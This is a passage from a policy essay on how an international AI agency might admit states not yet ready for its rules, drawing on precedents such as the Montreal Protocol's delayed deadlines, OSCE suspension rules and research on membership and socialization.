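The main loss is social pressure. A government that has no vote and has made no commitments gives the members less to praise or criticize, and its own citizens less to use against it. The Council of Europe's Assembly suspended Belarus's guest status in 1997, after President Alexander Lukashenko rewrote the constitution to increase his powers. Belarus never became a member, so it never weakened the Council's rules from inside, but Belarusians never gained the access to the Strasbourg court that Russians had for 24 years.

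### Full members with later deadlines

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for giving unready states full membership and more time. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year could delay compliance for ten years and still vote in the meantime. The table shows the final timetable for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrialized countries later moved their own final deadline earlier, so the gap between the two groups' deadlines grew to 14 years.

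| Required step for CFCs | Industrialized countries | Developing countries with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stop increasing use | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| First large cut | 75% by January 1994 | 50% by January 2005 |
| End use, apart from a few exemptions | January 1996 | January 2010 |

Other provisions gave developing countries reasons to join and to prepare. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. China and India held out until industrialized countries agreed in 1990 to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund set up to cover this cost also paid for small ozone offices in developing countries, whose staff met regularly in regional networks. These offices resembled the one that Marta's copied form created, but they were planned.

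The members also addressed the risk of dilution. After 1990, adjusting the timetable required the votes of two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of the developing countries that had been given the delay and a majority of the other members, so neither group could rewrite it alone.

The delay did some harm, because developing countries' use of CFCs rose before it fell, but they almost completely met the 2010 deadline. Governments could phase out CFCs without changing their aims, since substitutes existed and other countries were paying. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, so monitoring was still necessary long after the deadline.

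For an AI agency, the most useful part of this precedent is the limit of 0.3 kilograms. It reserved the delay for countries that were doing little damage, and a country that went over the limit could lose the delay. An agency could likewise give extra time only to states without data centres large enough to train advanced models. Those states could take a few years to pass laws and hire inspectors, but any ban on dangerous training would apply to them from the first day. They would have all the contact that comes with full membership while they delayed complying with the less urgent rules.

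### Votes that depend on compliance

An agency could let newcomers speak from the start but count their votes on a rule only after inspectors confirm that they follow it. In the earlier example of 31 states, the 20 latecomers could not have loosened the founders' rule until they had met it. The UN already has a mild version of this restriction, under which a member two years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly.

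A state can comply reluctantly and then vote to lower the standard. The agency would therefore need a second safeguard. It could, for example, require a simple majority to tighten a safety rule and a three-quarters majority to loosen it. Founders would have to define "tighten" carefully, since governments often disagree about which of two rules is safer.

Withholding votes from unready states still lets them join private discussions, so it does little to weaken persuasion. It could strengthen or weaken social influence. A government might work to earn the vote for the status it brings, or decide that the others had humiliated it and stop sending its best people. The second reaction is more likely from a great power. Neither the United States nor China would readily accept a vote that inspectors could take away, and Scher and colleagues would instead give both countries a permanent veto. Forethought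 would base votes on investment and start the United States with 52% of them. That might attract the United States, but it would also let other rich governments gain influence before anyone had persuaded them to change their views.

### Open meetings and closed files

Engineers can compare testing methods, explain why a test gave a misleading result and describe an accident in general terms without handing over the model. The agency should restrict access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone who copies them can run the model. It should also restrict details of newly found software flaws, which are as useful to an attacker as to a regulator.

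Scher and colleagues describe such a division in some detail. Agency officials would run the tests, and other parties might receive a summary of the results. No party could access a model it had not trained unless the owner agreed. Inspectors could examine training code and data under supervision but could not take storage devices away. The council could also invite selected parties into its debates and give them the sensitive information they needed to take part. The United States and China are a large exception, because the agency would pass them everything it learned without filtering it.

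Restricting access to evidence makes delegates harder to persuade. Marta changed her mind because she could check the inspector's argument against her own country's files. A delegate who receives only a summary, perhaps written by a rival's engineers, has less reason to believe it. Supervised joint testing would help, because a newcomer's engineers could put their own questions to a model without being able to copy it. They would learn more from a dangerous answer they obtained themselves than from a table in a report.

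### Benefits that wait for standards

The European Union lost much of its influence over Hungary at accession and recovered some of it by withholding money. An AI agency could keep similar leverage by admitting states early and delaying the most valuable benefits, but it would first have to decide what states must do to receive them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes letting states import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. Scher and colleagues' treaty would require a state to join before it could own the controlled hardware. Under Forethought's less demanding proposal, a state that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and the right to trade in AI products, even if it never joined.

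Chips are a promising reward because few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The reward would give less leverage if a state could buy adequate Chinese chips or download an open model that met its needs.

Rewards of this kind encourage adaptation, since a government may meet the standard only while it needs the chips. But its engineers still work with engineers from other states, and over time they may come to value the rules for other reasons. The agency should not withhold training and testing tools, though, because a state that lacks expertise cannot meet the standard without them.

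### Review, suspension and expulsion

Scher and colleagues would give a party 36 hours to acknowledge another party's complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the accused party give up hardware or call for sanctions. All parties would review the treaty every three years. The weak point is inspecting a suspected site, which needs the whole council's consent, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

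The OSCE faced a similar problem in 1992. Its members adopted "consensus minus one", which let them act against a state without its agreement if it was in clear, gross and uncorrected violation of its commitments. Kelley notes that they used the rule to suspend Yugoslavia the same year. Founders who want this safeguard need a council of more than two members, because on a council of two the accuser would decide alone.

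Expulsion is a poor threat. Davis (2025) observes in *Who Joins the Club?* that members rarely expel a state, even when they regret admitting it. Expulsion also ends the contact that was supposed to change the state, and when Russia left the Council of Europe, its citizens lost access to the European Court of Human Rights. Smaller penalties are more credible. An agency could suspend a member's vote and chip purchases but still let its engineers attend technical meetings.

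A time limit is another way to force a review. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that an agreement end after five years unless the parties accept conditions for relaxing its limits or extend it by another two years. A reluctant state could then escape the agreement by refusing both options. Founders worried that new members would weaken the agreement might prefer to make it permanent and let a newcomer's extra privileges expire unless the other members renewed them.

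### Different terms for different laggards

Kelley distinguishes between states that want different things, states that lack capacity and states that hold different beliefs. The best terms for admitting an unready state to an AI agency depend on similar differences.

A state with few AI rules and no settled policy is a good candidate for early full membership, because its officials are probably open to argument and it has little reason yet to fight for weak rules. The agency could set a date for the state's first AI law and withhold the state's vote on the relevant standards until that law is working. It should invite the people who will draft the law as well as the diplomats who will sign the treaty.

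A state that wants oversight but lacks engineers needs immediate help and deadlines it can meet. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would pay for capacity-building through voluntary contributions. The Montreal Protocol's fund was more dependable because each industrialized country owed an assessed amount. The state could receive advanced chips once it can keep them secure, and use computing abroad until then.

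Giving extra time to a state that has leading laboratories and rejects limits would be a mistake, because the state wants that time to keep training models. If the agency can manage without the state, it could offer observer status and access to technical meetings, but withhold votes and benefits until the state accepts the limits. If the agency would be pointless without the state, the founders will have to bargain with it, and it will probably get a veto. They should then write the most important limits into the founding agreement, because the state could veto them if they were proposed later. Once the limits are in the agreement, a veto can also be used to block their removal.

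### Is there time for a state to change?

China signed the test ban more than 16 years after it took its seat in Geneva. The quickest change Johnston traced was at the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Chinese officials went from suspicion to an official paper on "mutual security" in three years and four months.

AI systems have changed a great deal in less time than that. METR, a research organization, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours, about 270 times as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made up of puzzle environments, the best model scored about 0.5% when the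 test launched in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

If a delegate joined an AI agency when GPT-4 came out and changed her mind as quickly as the Chinese officials did, she would therefore have been persuaded about a technology that no longer existed. Under the earlier inequality, members facing a technology that changes this fast care less about distant improvements and should tolerate less dilution. Computing limits also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a state that kept to the same limit for five years could end up with a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing when it joined.

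Advocates of early admission can reply that laws often change faster than aims. Latvia dropped its citizenship quota about a month after parliament had passed it, once the Council of Europe made clear that the quota would keep the country out. An agency with deadlines and rewards does not have to wait for a state's aims to change. This is a good reply, but it relies on conditions and constraint instead of socialization.

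Governments can also change quickly after a shock. The United States asked developers for early access to their models about two months after the Mythos announcement. Officials who already knew their foreign counterparts might respond better to the next shock, and they could build those relationships within a year or two. Nobody has shown this for AI, but membership would have to do much less to achieve it than to change national aims.

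Finally, an agreement could slow the technology down and give institutions more time. Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last for decades. But the states with leading laboratories would have to accept the halt first, so socialization inside the agency could help preserve the agreement but not produce it. The situation is also somewhat less urgent than test scores suggest, because companies and armies take time to put a new model to use. Even so, the pace of AI development is a strong reason not to let any state postpone limits on dangerous training while it learns to want them.

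### Who would decide that a state is ready?

The scheme depends on members applying the entry rules honestly, and Davis gives good reasons to doubt that they would. She analysed more than 200 multilateral economic organizations and found that states were significantly more likely to belong if they were aligned with the existing members, whether she measured alignment by alliances or by similar votes at the UN. Trade ties also mattered, but alignment was the main predictor of membership, ahead of economic policy and the quality of government.

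Vague rules make this possible. In Davis's account, founders often leave the criteria loose and let members vote on each candidate, and few organizations require a standard review of whether a candidate complies. Allies get in faster and on easier terms than rivals, who face delays and further demands. Japan and South Korea had help entering the trade system because they were Cold War allies, while the Soviet Union and China stayed outside for decades.

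This finding is a problem for both sides of the debate. If members will keep a rival out whatever it does, the rival has no reason to reform in order to qualify. If they use low entry standards mainly to admit friends, early admission will reach few of the states it was meant to change. Members may also have been admitted partly because they already voted alike at the UN, which is another reason to be cautious about the studies of convergence. Davis doubts that members can expect much reform from a state that joins for status. Johnston would answer that a state has to keep earning its status after it joins, but this pressure works only while the other members are watching and willing to criticize.

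AI bodies already show some of this pattern. In Guey and colleagues' comparison, the bodies that select members by shared values are also the ones that focus on rights and safety. States outside those bodies are therefore the least likely to attend the meetings where officials discuss safety most closely.

Members have good reason to consider a state's geopolitical alignment before they share secrets with it, because an ally is less likely to steal a model's weights or pass a software flaw to its hackers. Alignment is a much worse reason to keep a country's engineers out of a discussion about measuring errors in a safety test. Davis's result is also an average across economic organizations, so it may not describe every case. The Baltic states reformed because they believed, correctly, that qualifying would get them in.

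Founders could reduce favouritism by giving members less discretion over admission. An AI agency could make entry to its technical meetings as automatic as joining the NPT for any government that named a responsible office and agreed to report serious accidents. For voting rights and access to chips, the agency could publish its tests in advance, have inspectors from several blocs apply them, and admit any state that passed unless a large majority objected. Governments like discretion, as Davis shows, and will not give it up easily. They are most likely to give it up for the technical meetings, where a rival's presence would harm them least.
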